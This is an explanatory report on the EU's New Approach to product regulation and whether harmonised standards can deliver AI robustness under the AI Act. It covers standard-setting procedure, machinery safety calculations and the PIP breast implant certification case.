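# Can harmonised standards deliver AI robustness? The EU's New Approach from product safety to the AI Act

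## What is the New Approach, and how does a standard acquire legal force?

The New Approach is the method the European Union has used since 1985 to regulate the safety of many industrial products, including toys, lifts, machinery and radio equipment. EU law sets essential requirements, which are the safety results a product must achieve, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. These bodies are private organisations in which national delegations of experts draft standards by consensus. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, authorities must presume that a product made to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

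The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the same method to AI systems it classes as high-risk. It requires these systems to be robust, meaning able to keep their performance within stated limits under stated disturbances, errors or changes of input. The Act does not state the limits. The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for specifications on ten subjects, including robustness, according to its published answers on AI standards.

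### Why detailed directives stalled

Before 1985, the European Community harmonised product rules by writing the technical detail into each directive. The European Commission (2022) calls this the Old Approach in its official handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, and attributes it to national authorities' doubts about manufacturers' rigour on health and safety. In legal metrology, the law on measuring instruments, some authorities even issued the certificates of conformity themselves. Until 1986, such a directive needed the agreement of every member state, so a single government could hold up the directive, or any later amendment, over a technical detail.

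Meanwhile, national rules kept multiplying. From 1983, a Community directive required governments to notify the Commission and one another of draft technical regulations, then wait three months before adopting them, or six if anyone objected. This slowed the growth of new trade barriers but did little about existing ones. In March 1985, the British trade minister Paul Channon told Parliament that technical harmonisation had proved "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

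In February 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not bar imports of Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for containing less alcohol than German law required of a liqueur. Under this case law, a product lawfully sold in one member state may in principle be sold in all of them, and a state may exclude it only by a proportionate measure that serves a legitimate public interest. The Blue Guide concludes that if only a breach of an essential requirement could justify excluding a product, Community law no longer needed to include non-essential detail. But authorities now had to accept goods they could not vouch for, and the Court had no means of giving them grounds to trust those goods.

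The Low Voltage Directive of 1973, which covers most electrical equipment running on mains voltage, already offered a model for shorter laws. It sets out its safety objectives in about a page and leaves matters such as insulation and clearances to standards. In July 1984 the Council of member states' ministers called for the Community to extend this practice of leaving technical characteristics to standards. A year later it approved a general clause that closely follows the 1973 wording. Under this clause, products may go on sale only if they do not endanger persons, domestic animals or goods when properly installed, maintained and used.

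### The Resolution of 1985 and the renewal of 2008

On 7 May 1985 the Council (1985) adopted its Resolution on a new approach to technical harmonisation and standards, which sets out four principles. First, directives harmonise only the essential safety requirements, or other requirements in the general interest, that a product must meet to move freely. Second, standards organisations draw up the technical specifications, taking account of the current stage of technology. Third, those specifications remain voluntary. Fourth, national authorities must nonetheless presume that a product made to a harmonised standard meets the essential requirements, while a manufacturer who doesn't follow the standard must prove that the product meets them. Channon, who attended the meeting, told Parliament afterwards that the new arrangements would simplify and speed up the setting of product standards (Hansard,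 1985).

The Council wanted the essential requirements to be precise enough to create enforceable obligations and to let a certification body certify a product "straight away" where no standard existed. The legal duty therefore comes from the requirements themselves, and a standard makes compliance cheaper and more predictable. The Resolution also ruled out approval before sale as a general practice. Authorities would instead make spot checks on the market, and could withdraw an unsafe product even if it carried a valid certificate.

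According to the Blue Guide, the New Approach suits only fields where legislators can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, where the products are similar enough to share the same requirements, and where the products or hazards are suitable for standardisation. The AI Act's robustness requirement has to meet the same conditions, and it covers systems as different as a recruitment filter and a safety component in a machine.

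The negotiators of the first directives soon found that requirements and standards alone did not create enough trust between governments. In 1989 and 1990 the Council therefore added common procedures for checking products, called the Global Approach. About 27 directives came to use elements of the New Approach, compared with roughly 700 traditional directives for industrial products. The comparison understates the reach of the New Approach, because one directive built around a type of hazard can cover a whole industry.

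Two acts of 9 July 2008 renewed the system and gave it its present name, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Regulation 765/2008 applies directly and contains the rules on the CE marking and on accreditation, the official confirmation that an assessment body is competent. It also contained the rules on market surveillance until a separate regulation replaced them in 2021. Decision 768/2008 is a template for future laws, with standard definitions, assessment procedures and duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors. Its provisions bind companies only when a later law copies or refers to them, which the EU institutions have committed to doing as systematically as possible.

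According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), the template had shaped 23 laws by 2022. The Commission judged the NLF effective on all four of its objectives, but it was evaluating its own framework and could not quantify the benefits. Its reservations are more relevant to AI. The framework's effectiveness may depend on the prompt delivery of standards, which is outside the framework's control. The framework also focuses on the moment when a product goes on the market, and the Commission thought that products substantially modified later may require "a more dynamic notion of compliance". It was thinking mainly of remanufactured goods in the circular economy, but software that changes after sale raises the same problem more often.

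### From request to citation

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets out the procedure for making a harmonised standard. Three organisations can write one: CEN for most fields, CENELEC for electrotechnical matters and ETSI for telecommunications. The process starts with a standardisation request from the Commission. Before issuing it, the Commission consults the three organisations, EU-funded stakeholder groups and relevant experts, and puts the draft request to a committee of member states. The request specifies what the standard must contain and when it is due. The organisation that receives it has one month to accept or refuse.

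Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, may decide whether to accept a request, open the work items needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. While the European work is under way, these bodies may not publish national standards that would prejudice it.

A technical committee then writes the text. For the AI Act this is JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards body and draft through national delegations. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and counsellors to point out quality problems early, but they do not draft. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the controlled vocabulary that the drafters use. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should"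 a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, so a robustness clause written with "should" is not binding.

Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the draft against the law. The national bodies then circulate the draft for public enquiry and collect comments, and the committee revises it in response. Next, the national bodies hold a formal vote. If they adopt the standard, each must publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

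At this point the document is already a harmonised standard, because the legal definition requires only that a European standards body has adopted it at the Commission's request, but it has no special legal effect yet. The Commission and the standards body must together assess whether the text fulfils the request, and the Commission must satisfy itself that the standard meets the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission can refuse publication or attach restrictions. If satisfied, it cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal through an implementing decision. The presumption of conformity applies from the date set in that decision.

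This process takes six years on average, and a Commission proposal of 6 October 2026 aims to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Industry blames much of the delay on the last stage. *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europes standardisation system* (2024), by DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for digital companies, attributes significant delays in citation to procedures the Commission introduced after a 2016 court ruling. The association's members have an obvious interest in faster citation. The check they object to is also the main point at which a public authority examines the finished text before it takes legal effect, so some of the time saved there would come from weaker public control.

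The October proposal would replace the 2012 Regulation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, cites the uncertain legal status of harmonised standards and the system's limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, as reasons for the change. The Commission wants clearer deadlines, the use of interim results to support conformity, and a role for other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised. Parliament and Council have not yet examined the text, and the 2012 procedure remains in force until they adopt it.

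### What the presumption covers

A harmonised standard normally has an annex with a table that matches legal requirements to the clauses meant to satisfy them. The standards bodies label this annex ZA, ZB or ZZ, and practitioners call it Annex Z. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements in the table. If a directive has twenty requirements and the table covers three, a manufacturer who follows the standard fully gains the presumption for those three and must demonstrate compliance with the other seventeen in some other way.

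The rule is strict because, without the table, a manufacturer would not know which legal duties the standard covers, and an inspector would not know which to presume met. International standards from ISO and IEC, the two global standards organisations, lack the annex, and the European edition may also differ in substance. Only the European edition cited in the Official Journal creates the presumption, even where the rest of the text is identical. Bisconti and Galisai want the mapping for AI standards to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague table weakens the presumption and invites litigation.

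A manufacturer who uses a cited standard must still analyse all the product's risks, work out which essential requirements apply and check whether the standard deals with each of them, since the product may pose a risk that the drafters never considered. Naming a standard in the paperwork has no effect unless the manufacturer has applied it. A manufacturer can apply just the clauses that correspond to particular legal requirements, and the presumption of conformity then covers only the requirements those clauses address.

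The use of harmonised standards is voluntary so that the law does not tie manufacturers to existing technology. A manufacturer with a better design can follow a national standard, an international one or its own specification, and the legislature need not amend the essential requirements each time engineers find a new solution. The manufacturer must then explain in more detail in its technical file how the chosen solution meets the law, for instance through a deeper risk assessment or a gap analysis. In 1985 the Council expected such manufacturers to obtain an attestation from an independent body, and the Blue Guide notes that outside assessment is still the more common route for them. This extra work costs money, so a small firm may feel it has little choice but to use the harmonised standards.

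A maker who uses a cited standard need only show that the product matches the relevant clauses, and the burden of disproving conformity then falls on the authority. Other makers must show that the product meets the essential requirement itself. The European Commission describes the effect for AI providers in the same way. The presumption of conformity is rebuttable, so an authority can still act if it has evidence that the product is dangerous, but it must produce that evidence itself. For a complex product, this may require expertise and equipment that the maker has and the authority lacks.

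### Assessment, marking and surveillance

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer demonstrates, before sale, that a product meets the requirements. EU law sets out several versions of this procedure, called modules, and the legislature chooses among them for each type of product. Under the least demanding module, internal production control, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone and signs a declaration. Under the most demanding, an outside organisation examines the design and audits the manufacturer's entire quality system. This organisation is called a notified body because a member state, after checking its competence and designating it, notifies it to the Commission and the other member states. Manufacturers commonly pay the notified body they use.

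Standards affect the choice of conformity assessment procedure as well as the burden of proof. Under the laws on toys, lifts, machinery, radio equipment and several other products, applying harmonised standards gives the maker more procedures to choose from and sometimes removes the need for a third party. A cited standard can therefore remove an outside check while also making the product harder for an authority to challenge. This is efficient if the standard is good, but it removes two protections if the standard is weak.

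After the assessment, the manufacturer affixes the CE marking to declare, on its sole responsibility, that the product conforms to all the EU laws that provide for the marking. No authority awards the marking, though buyers often mistake it for official approval. It carries a notified body's identification number only when such a body took part in the production phase. A machine whose design a notified body has examined may therefore carry the same marking as one that no outside body has examined.

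Most products go on sale without prior approval, so national authorities check goods already on the market, which is known as market surveillance. Inspectors can demand the technical documentation, test samples and order a withdrawal or recall. In the Blue Guide, the European Commission describes the system as a chain that runs from the factory through testing, notified bodies and accreditation to market surveillance, and says the whole system depends on that last link. In *Towards the EU Product Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC points to a surge of unsafe and non-compliant goods, especially from online marketplaces outside the EU, and asks for updated surveillance rules in a planned European Product Act.

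### A worked example: keeping hands away from moving parts

A packaging machine may have a chain drive behind a mesh guard. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires the machine's maker to design moving parts to prevent contact that could lead to accidents, or to fit guards where the risk persists. A guard must stand at an adequate distance from the danger zone, but the Directive gives no figure for that distance.

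The figures are in EN ISO 13857, a harmonised standard on the safety distances that keep arms and legs out of hazard zones. They are based on human anatomy, since more of the arm can pass through a larger opening. For square openings and people aged 14 or over, the values include the following.

| Side of the opening | Part of the body that can enter | Minimum distance to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
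| over 8 mm, up to 10 mm | finger up to the knuckle | 25 mm |
| over 12 mm, up to 20 mm | hand | 120 mm |
| over 30 mm, up to 40 mm | arm | 200 mm |
| over 40 mm, up to 120 mm | arm up to the shoulder | 850 mm |

The distances hold under stated assumptions, including that the guard keeps its shape and position and that nobody uses a tool to extend their reach.

The maker begins with a risk assessment and identifies the chain as a hazard. It chooses a mesh with 20 mm openings, for which the standard sets a minimum distance of 120 mm, and mounts the guard at least that far from the chain. It puts the drawing, the measurement and the reference to the standard in the technical file. The maker can assess conformity itself for a machine of this kind, so it signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking without an outside inspection of the guard.

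An inspector who visits the customer's factory two years later needs the file and a ruler. Another inspector with a different ruler will get the same reading, and the length of human arms will not have changed since the sale. Bisconti and Galisai write that standardisation assumes stable methods like this, which independent parties can apply with consistent results.

If the mesh measures 20 mm and the chain is 120 mm behind it, the inspector must presume that the guard satisfies the duty on contact through the mesh. The presumption does not cover the machine's noise or wiring, which the standard does not address. If the chain is only 90 mm away, the presumption does not apply, but the maker has not necessarily broken the law. It may still comply by using a sensor that stops the chain before a hand reaches it, but it must prove that this works. A guard can match the table and still let a worker's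 fingers reach the chain. The authority can then order the machine off the market, but it must prove the danger, and every other machine built to the same figures keeps the presumption until someone corrects the standard or restricts its citation.

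## What is the record in machinery?

Machinery is the strongest case for the New Approach. The EU adopted its first Machinery Directive in 1989, and since 1995 every new machine sold in the European Economic Area has had to meet the essential requirements. The law covers products from lawnmowers to complete production lines. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) gives two figures for the number of harmonised standards that confer a presumption of conformity, "over 700" in one passage and "approximately 800" in another. About 30% of these standards derive from international ones. In 2015, 98% of the EU's some 90,000 machinery makers had fewer than 250 employees.

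### Three tiers of standards

Machinery standards form three tiers. Type A standards set out concepts and design principles for all machines. Each type B standard applies to many machines and covers either one aspect of safety, such as the reach distances behind a mesh guard, or one kind of safeguard. Each type C standard covers a single category of machine. A maker usually needs all three types. One respondent to the Commission's consultation complained of having to buy a set of A and B standards, mostly at €50 to €200 each, to understand one C standard.

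The central type A standard, EN ISO 12100, sets out a procedure for assessing and reducing risk. The designer defines the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, and lists its hazards in every phase of its life, from setting up to cleaning and clearing faults. For each hazard, the designer estimates the severity and probability of harm and decides whether the risk needs reducing. The measures follow a fixed order. The designer first removes the hazard by design where possible, then adds guards or protective devices where it is not, and finally uses warnings and instructions for the risk that remains.

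Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, apply this procedure to a paper-cutting guillotine. They work at the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, whose experts helped to write the machinery standards. The guillotine has a bar that clamps the stack of paper and a knife that cuts it. The bar can crush a hand, the moving knife can sever it, and even the stationary knife can cut it. The designer cannot reduce the forces without making the machine useless, and the operator's side has to stay open because the operator lines up the paper there. The designer can enclose the other sides and link the knife to the bar so that the bar covers the blade at rest. To protect people from the moving bar and knife, the designer adds a two-hand control, which keeps both of the operator's hands out of the way during the cut, and a light curtain,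 which stops the cut if someone else reaches in.

A type C standard does much of this work once for a whole category of machine. For machines built to it, its requirements also take precedence over the general ones, as ISO (2026) states in a draft revision of its standard on validating control systems. The maker must still look for hazards that the type C standard leaves out.

### From risk to a required performance level

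EN ISO 13849-1, a type B standard, covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a motor when a guard door opens. If these parts fail, a safeguard such as a light curtain no longer protects anyone. The standard applies to electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts, and almost all type C standards refer to it. In a survey that ISO and IEC ran in 2012 and 2013, about 90% of 715 respondents used it.

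The standard grades the reliability of a safety function in five performance levels, from a, the lowest, to e. To find the level a machine needs, the designer answers three questions about the hazard as it would be without the safety function:

- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious?
- Is exposure rare or frequent? It counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there.
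- Could a person realistically avoid the harm, for example because the machine moves slowly?

The answers determine a level, and each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A rate of 10⁻⁶ means one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

| Level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
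|---|---|---|---|
| a | slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 |
| b | slight injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | slight injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid; or serious injury, rare exposure and avoidable | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | serious injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
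| e | serious injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The guillotine needs level e because the operator reaches under the knife all day and could not pull away in time. A designer may lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, for instance because comparable machines with the same safeguards have few serious accidents.

This table contains most of the judgement about acceptable risk. Changing the answer on frequency or avoidability moves the requirement by one level, and changing the one on severity moves it by two. The committee that wrote the standard decided how much reliability each combination of answers requires, so a designer only has to classify the hazard.

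### Calculating the level achieved

The designer then calculates whether the planned circuit reaches the required level, using four inputs that ISO (2023) kept in the latest edition.

The standard sorts circuits by architecture into five categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the safety function. Category B can reach at most level b, and category 1 at most level c. Category 2 adds automatic tests, but a fault between tests can still do harm. In category 3, a single fault does not disable the function, usually because a second channel takes over. Category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

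The measure of component reliability is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), in years. For parts that wear with use, manufacturers publish B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. Dividing B10D by a tenth of the yearly number of operations gives the MTTFD.

**Diagnostic coverage.** This is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect.

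In a common-cause failure, something such as heat, dirt or a voltage surge knocks out both channels at once. The designer scores points for measures against this, such as separate wiring, and needs at least 65 out of 100.

The designer can then read the result from a chart in the standard without knowing the mathematics behind it. The chart is derived from Markov models, which calculate how likely a system is to move from a working state to a failed one.

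### A worked example: a guard door at level d

Suppose a guard door covers moving parts that could crush a hand, which is a serious injury. An operator opens the door once an hour for less than three minutes, which counts as rare exposure, but the parts move so fast that the operator is unlikely to escape them. The safety function that stops the motor when the door opens must therefore reach level d.

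Hauke and colleagues describe a circuit that does this with two channels. In one, a switch on the door directly releases a contactor, a heavy-duty relay that cuts power to the motor. In the other, a different kind of switch signals an ordinary programmable controller, which releases another contactor. The machine runs 16 hours a day all year and its door opens once an hour, or 5,840 times a year.

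| Channel | Part | MTTFD in years | Dangerous failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | door switch | 34,247 | 99% |
| 1 | contactor | 4,452 | 99% |
| 2 | door switch | 171 | 99% |
| 2 | programmable controller | 30 | 60% |
| 2 | contactor | 4,452 | 99% |

The switch in channel 2, for example, has a B10D of 100,000 operations, so its MTTFD is 100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 5,840) = 171 years. The parts of a channel work in series, so their failure rates add. Adding the reciprocals of the MTTFD values and inverting the sum gives an MTTFD of 3,940 years for channel 1 and 25.4 years for channel 2, where the controller accounts for most of the failures.

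In this category the standard caps the value of any channel at 100 years, which stops a designer from making up for a weak design with one exceptionally durable part. A formula in the standard then merges the two channels into a single value:

MTTFD = ⅔ × [100 + 25.4 − 1 ÷ (1/100 + 1/25.4)] ≈ 70 years

The average diagnostic coverage is 66%, weighted towards the parts that fail most often. The measures against common-cause failure score exactly 65 points: 15 for separating the channels, 15 for overvoltage protection and 35 for protection against environmental influences.

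For a category 3 circuit with these values, the rate of dangerous failures is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 700 years of continuous operation, which is within the band for level d. Channel 2 alone would fail dangerously about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is only level b. The circuit reaches level d with an ordinary controller because another channel stops the motor if the controller fails.

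The result is an estimate. Hauke and colleagues write that nobody can determine the probability of failure exactly, and that the simplified method tends to err on the side of caution. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on the calculation, notes that different estimation methods can produce different failure rates for the same system. But an inspector can check every input against a data sheet, a wiring diagram or the machine itself, and repeat the arithmetic.

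The calculation covers random hardware failures. Design errors and software errors are in the product from the start, so wear figures can't predict them. For these errors, the standard prescribes working methods, including a written specification, module tests and documentation, and its demands are stricter at higher levels. Hauke and colleagues also advise against treating complex electronics such as programmable controllers as "well-tried" components, a status that simpler parts can earn through long use. Machinery has the New Approach's most precise standards, but even there the drafters had no failure rate for software and regulated how engineers develop it.

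### What the Commission's evaluation found

The European Commission assessed how the 2006 version of the Directive had worked from 2010 to 2016. A contractor, Technopolis, gathered trade, accident and inspection data, ran public and targeted surveys and interviewed 44 people. The surveys drew 405 different respondents, 61% of them companies or industry associations.

About 84% of respondents said the protection of users had increased over the previous ten years, and 70% said machinery accidents had fallen. They were more divided on compliance, with 45% thinking the number of unsafe or non-compliant machines had fallen and 36% thinking it had risen. The Commission acknowledged that the respondents were not a representative sample and that businesses generally favour existing rules because changes cost them money.

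Respondents estimated that about 90% of conformity assessments involved no notified body. A joint inspection campaign by 13 member states examined chainsaws and vehicle lifts, both on the Directive's list of 23 more dangerous categories. It found significantly more technical faults in products that a notified body had examined than in those their makers had assessed alone, and every product without a technical fault had been self-assessed. These results contradicted businesses' view that outside examination protects users better.

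Makers of listed machines may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The campaign is therefore some evidence, though weak, that a complete standard can protect users at least as well as an outside examination. It covered only two kinds of product, and more competent makers may have been more likely to choose self-assessment.

The trade results are easier to interpret. Only 9% of respondents said that another EU country had refused to recognise their product's approval in the previous five years. Machinery trade between member states reached about €684 billion in 2015, although the Commission accepted that it could not attribute this to the 2006 Directive alone.

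### How many machines comply?

Nobody knows how well machinery complies with the rules. Inspectors found non-compliance in 6% of inspections in Austria and 79% in Denmark. These figures are a poor measure of how compliant the machines are, because countries chose different products to inspect and sometimes used different methods. An authority that follows up complaints will find more faults than one that picks machines at random.

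Inspections are also few. The 19 countries with complete data together carried out about 7,200 a year from 2010 to 2013. Sweden reported 1,904 a year, while Italy, one of the EU's largest machinery producers, reported 103. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands supplied no figures. Around three-quarters of the businesses consulted had not had a machinery inspection in five years, and nearly three-quarters of all respondents thought the authorities' monitoring had little or no effect.

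From 2010 to 2016, member states notified the European Commission of 45 measures against unsafe machines with a CE marking. The Commission ruled on 18 of them and found them all justified. Market surveillance is the last step in the system, but there were so few inspections that the low number of notifications is not evidence that unsafe machines were rare. The Commission judged enforcement insufficient, and some companies said they gained less from the Directive because they had to compete with firms that ignored it.

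### Did standards reduce accidents?

Between 2008 and 2013, fatal accidents in manufacturing, construction and agriculture, the sectors that use most machinery, fell by 767, or 29%. Accidents that caused more than three days' absence fell by about 473,000, or 28%. Both figures allow for changes in employment. In 2013 these sectors still had 1,863 fatal accidents and nearly 1.2 million others.

The data do not show whether a machine was involved, or whether a faulty machine or human error was the cause, and they generally include road accidents during work. The European Commission therefore concluded that it could not establish a clear link between the Directive and the decline in accidents. Yet in its cost-benefit analysis, it counted the value of the whole decline, about €401 million a year, as a saving against the Directive's estimated cost of €136 million. It acknowledged in a footnote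 that work culture or better health care could have contributed. On these figures, the Directive would need to have caused about a third of the decline for the avoided accidents alone to cover its cost.

The law applies to new machines, so its effect on accidents depends on how fast owners replace old ones. Hauke and colleagues assume that the guillotine lasts about 20 years. If machines generally last that long and owners replace them at a steady pace, they replaced about a quarter of them between 2008 and 2013. The old machines would have dated from 1988 to 1993, before compliance became compulsory, so their replacements were probably safer. But suppose every accident had involved a machine, and old and new machines had been equally dangerous. Even if the replacements had caused no accidents, the total would have fallen by only a quarter. Something else must therefore explain part of the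 decline, unless the oldest machines were much more dangerous than the rest.

Several things could explain the decline. EU workplace law regulates the conditions in which employees use machines in the same factories. According to the European Parliament's *Minimum safety and health requirements for the use of work equipment* (2017), a summary in its legislative database, the Commission's evaluation of that body of law found that it protected workers adequately. Either set of rules could therefore have contributed to the decline. Automation also keeps hands away from moving parts, whatever the standard for guards. The period began just before the recession of 2009, and adjusting for employment does not account for shorter hours or idle machines.

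Accidents among plant and machine operators fell by 46%, considerably more than in the sectors as a whole. Safer machines could explain this, but so could a fall in the number of operators, and the Commission does not say whether the 46% accounts for such a fall.

Any improvement in machine safety would not be due to harmonised standards alone either. The Commission thought that standardisation, conformity assessment and market surveillance would probably exist in some form without the Directive. But it also cited an earlier study which found that many national laws before 1989 did not regulate machine safety sufficiently. Standards very probably prevented injuries, because a guard at the right distance or a second stop channel interrupts a known path to harm. How many they prevented is unknown, so the case for them in machinery rests more on sound engineering than on accident statistics.

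### Conditions for success

The method worked best where the hazards were already familiar. Engineers had long known how machines crush, cut and trap people, so EN ISO 12100 could list the dangers. Standards for new kinds of machine came late. In the consultation, 83% of respondents rated the standards good or very good at keeping up with technology, but they rated the supply of standards for innovative products poorly. They reported gaps for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, and for automated vehicles. The European Commission confirmed that no harmonised standard gave full specifications for 3D printers.

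Machinery also has measurable stand-ins for safety. People can check whether a guard is far enough from a blade, or whether a stop circuit is reliable enough, without waiting for an injury. These measures work because their causal link to injury is well understood. For example, a guard at the right distance prevents a hand from reaching the blade. Where the link was less certain, as with software, the standards set rules for the development process instead.

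General standards needed machine-specific ones, known as type C standards, to complete them. EN ISO 13849-1 defines performance level d, but someone still has to decide whether the door on a particular machine needs it. A type C committee can make that decision once for everyone, using the accident history of that kind of machine. Respondents reported that type C standards were missing for some products made in small numbers and for some of the 23 more dangerous categories of machinery.

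Finally, the product changed little after it was sold. The maker of the guard door can assess its circuit once, because the circuit will not change, and can predict its wear. The switch in channel 2, for example, needs replacing after about 17 years. If the owner rebuilds the machine, the law may treat it as new. CECIMO (2019), the association of European machine-tool makers, credits the New Approach with helping the Directive cope well with new technology, though its members benefit from that approach. Respondents to the Commission's targeted survey were less confident about the future. While 56% said the Directive had largely or entirely dealt with innovation so far, 49% expected it to do so over the next ten years.

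The European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) notes that products now change after sale, for example through software updates or machine learning systems that keep learning. The Commission had already proposed a Machinery Regulation in April 2021 to replace the Machinery Directive, according to the *Machinery Directive* entry on its regulatory scoreboard. The Regulation, adopted in 2023, includes provisions on machines with self-evolving behaviour.

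## Where has the method failed in other products?

Outside machinery, the New Approach has failed in three main ways. A notified body kept certifying breast implants while their maker was secretly filling many of them with industrial silicone. Cybersecurity standards for radio equipment came too late for the law they supported, and the Commission then found gaps in them. Some sellers ignore the rules, and authorities catch only some of the products they sell. Better standards could have helped only with the radio equipment, so the three failures have different implications for AI.

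### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Under the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, it needed a notified body's approval to affix the CE marking, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP submitted its design on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later. The design specified a silicone gel made by the American company NuSil.

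PIP did not keep to this design. The legal scholars Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* how, to save money, managers filled some implants with medical gel and others, at random, with a much cheaper industrial gel. PIP left its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices to suggest that it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. French criminal investigators found that the substitution began in October 2002. TÜV had certified a design and a set of procedures, but PIP sold a different product under the same CE marking.

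In March 2010 inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory and found the other gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and French courts convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of defective implants sold between 2001 and 2010 at nearly a million. It counts some 30,000 affected women in France, more than 18,000 of whom had their implants removed. The Harley Medical Group, a British clinic chain, estimates the worldwide total at about 400,000 women.

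The medical harm was narrower than these numbers suggest. SCENIHR, an EU scientific committee, confirmed in *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014) that PIP implants ruptured earlier and far more often than other makes. But it found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than any other ruptured implant, and no convincing reason to remove intact ones routinely. A later EU committee, SCHEER, put the rupture rate at about 23% and thought the shell's poor quality was the probable cause.

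### What did the notified body have to check?

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel.

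Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification served only to meet the conditions for selling the product, and that TÜV had no duty to protect patients. It also considered announced visits sufficient as long as there was no sign of improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the Directive required.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, because the Directive allowed these measures without requiring them. But the body did have to be alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to decide whether the certificate could stand. The Court also said, contrary to the German appeal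 court, that the purpose of certification was to protect the people who use the devices. National law determines whether those people can claim damages from a careless notified body.

This protection has a gap, because the duty to investigate arises only when there is evidence of a problem, and an auditor who reads prepared documents during announced visits is unlikely to find any. The Directive also required notified bodies to presume that a quality system built to harmonised standards met the legal requirements. The presumption of conformity therefore affected the audit itself, as well as any later dispute with an authority.

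### Could TÜV have noticed the fraud?

French courts thought so. The criminal investigation had shown that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants of the certified type. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November.

In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence confirmed that TÜV was liable. The court accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It ordered TÜV to pay each successful claimant €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021).

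TÜV replied that the mismatch was hard to see because an auditor would have had to pick out orders for one gel among many raw materials, work out how much gel the year's production needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It argued that nobody would do this without a reason for suspicion, and that the complaints data gave none. From 2002 to 2007 the reported rupture rate was about 0.04%, in line with other makers. The later estimate of 23% covers older implants, but the difference is so large that the early reports probably missed many ruptures.

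In May 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed with the appeal court that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. But it overturned part of the judgment because the appeal court had blamed TÜV for certificates going back to April 2001, before the fraud began. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court's rulings that day had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, whereas TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the court had quashed all or part of several judgments and sent the case to Lyon. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites a further ruling, from January 2024, under which the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

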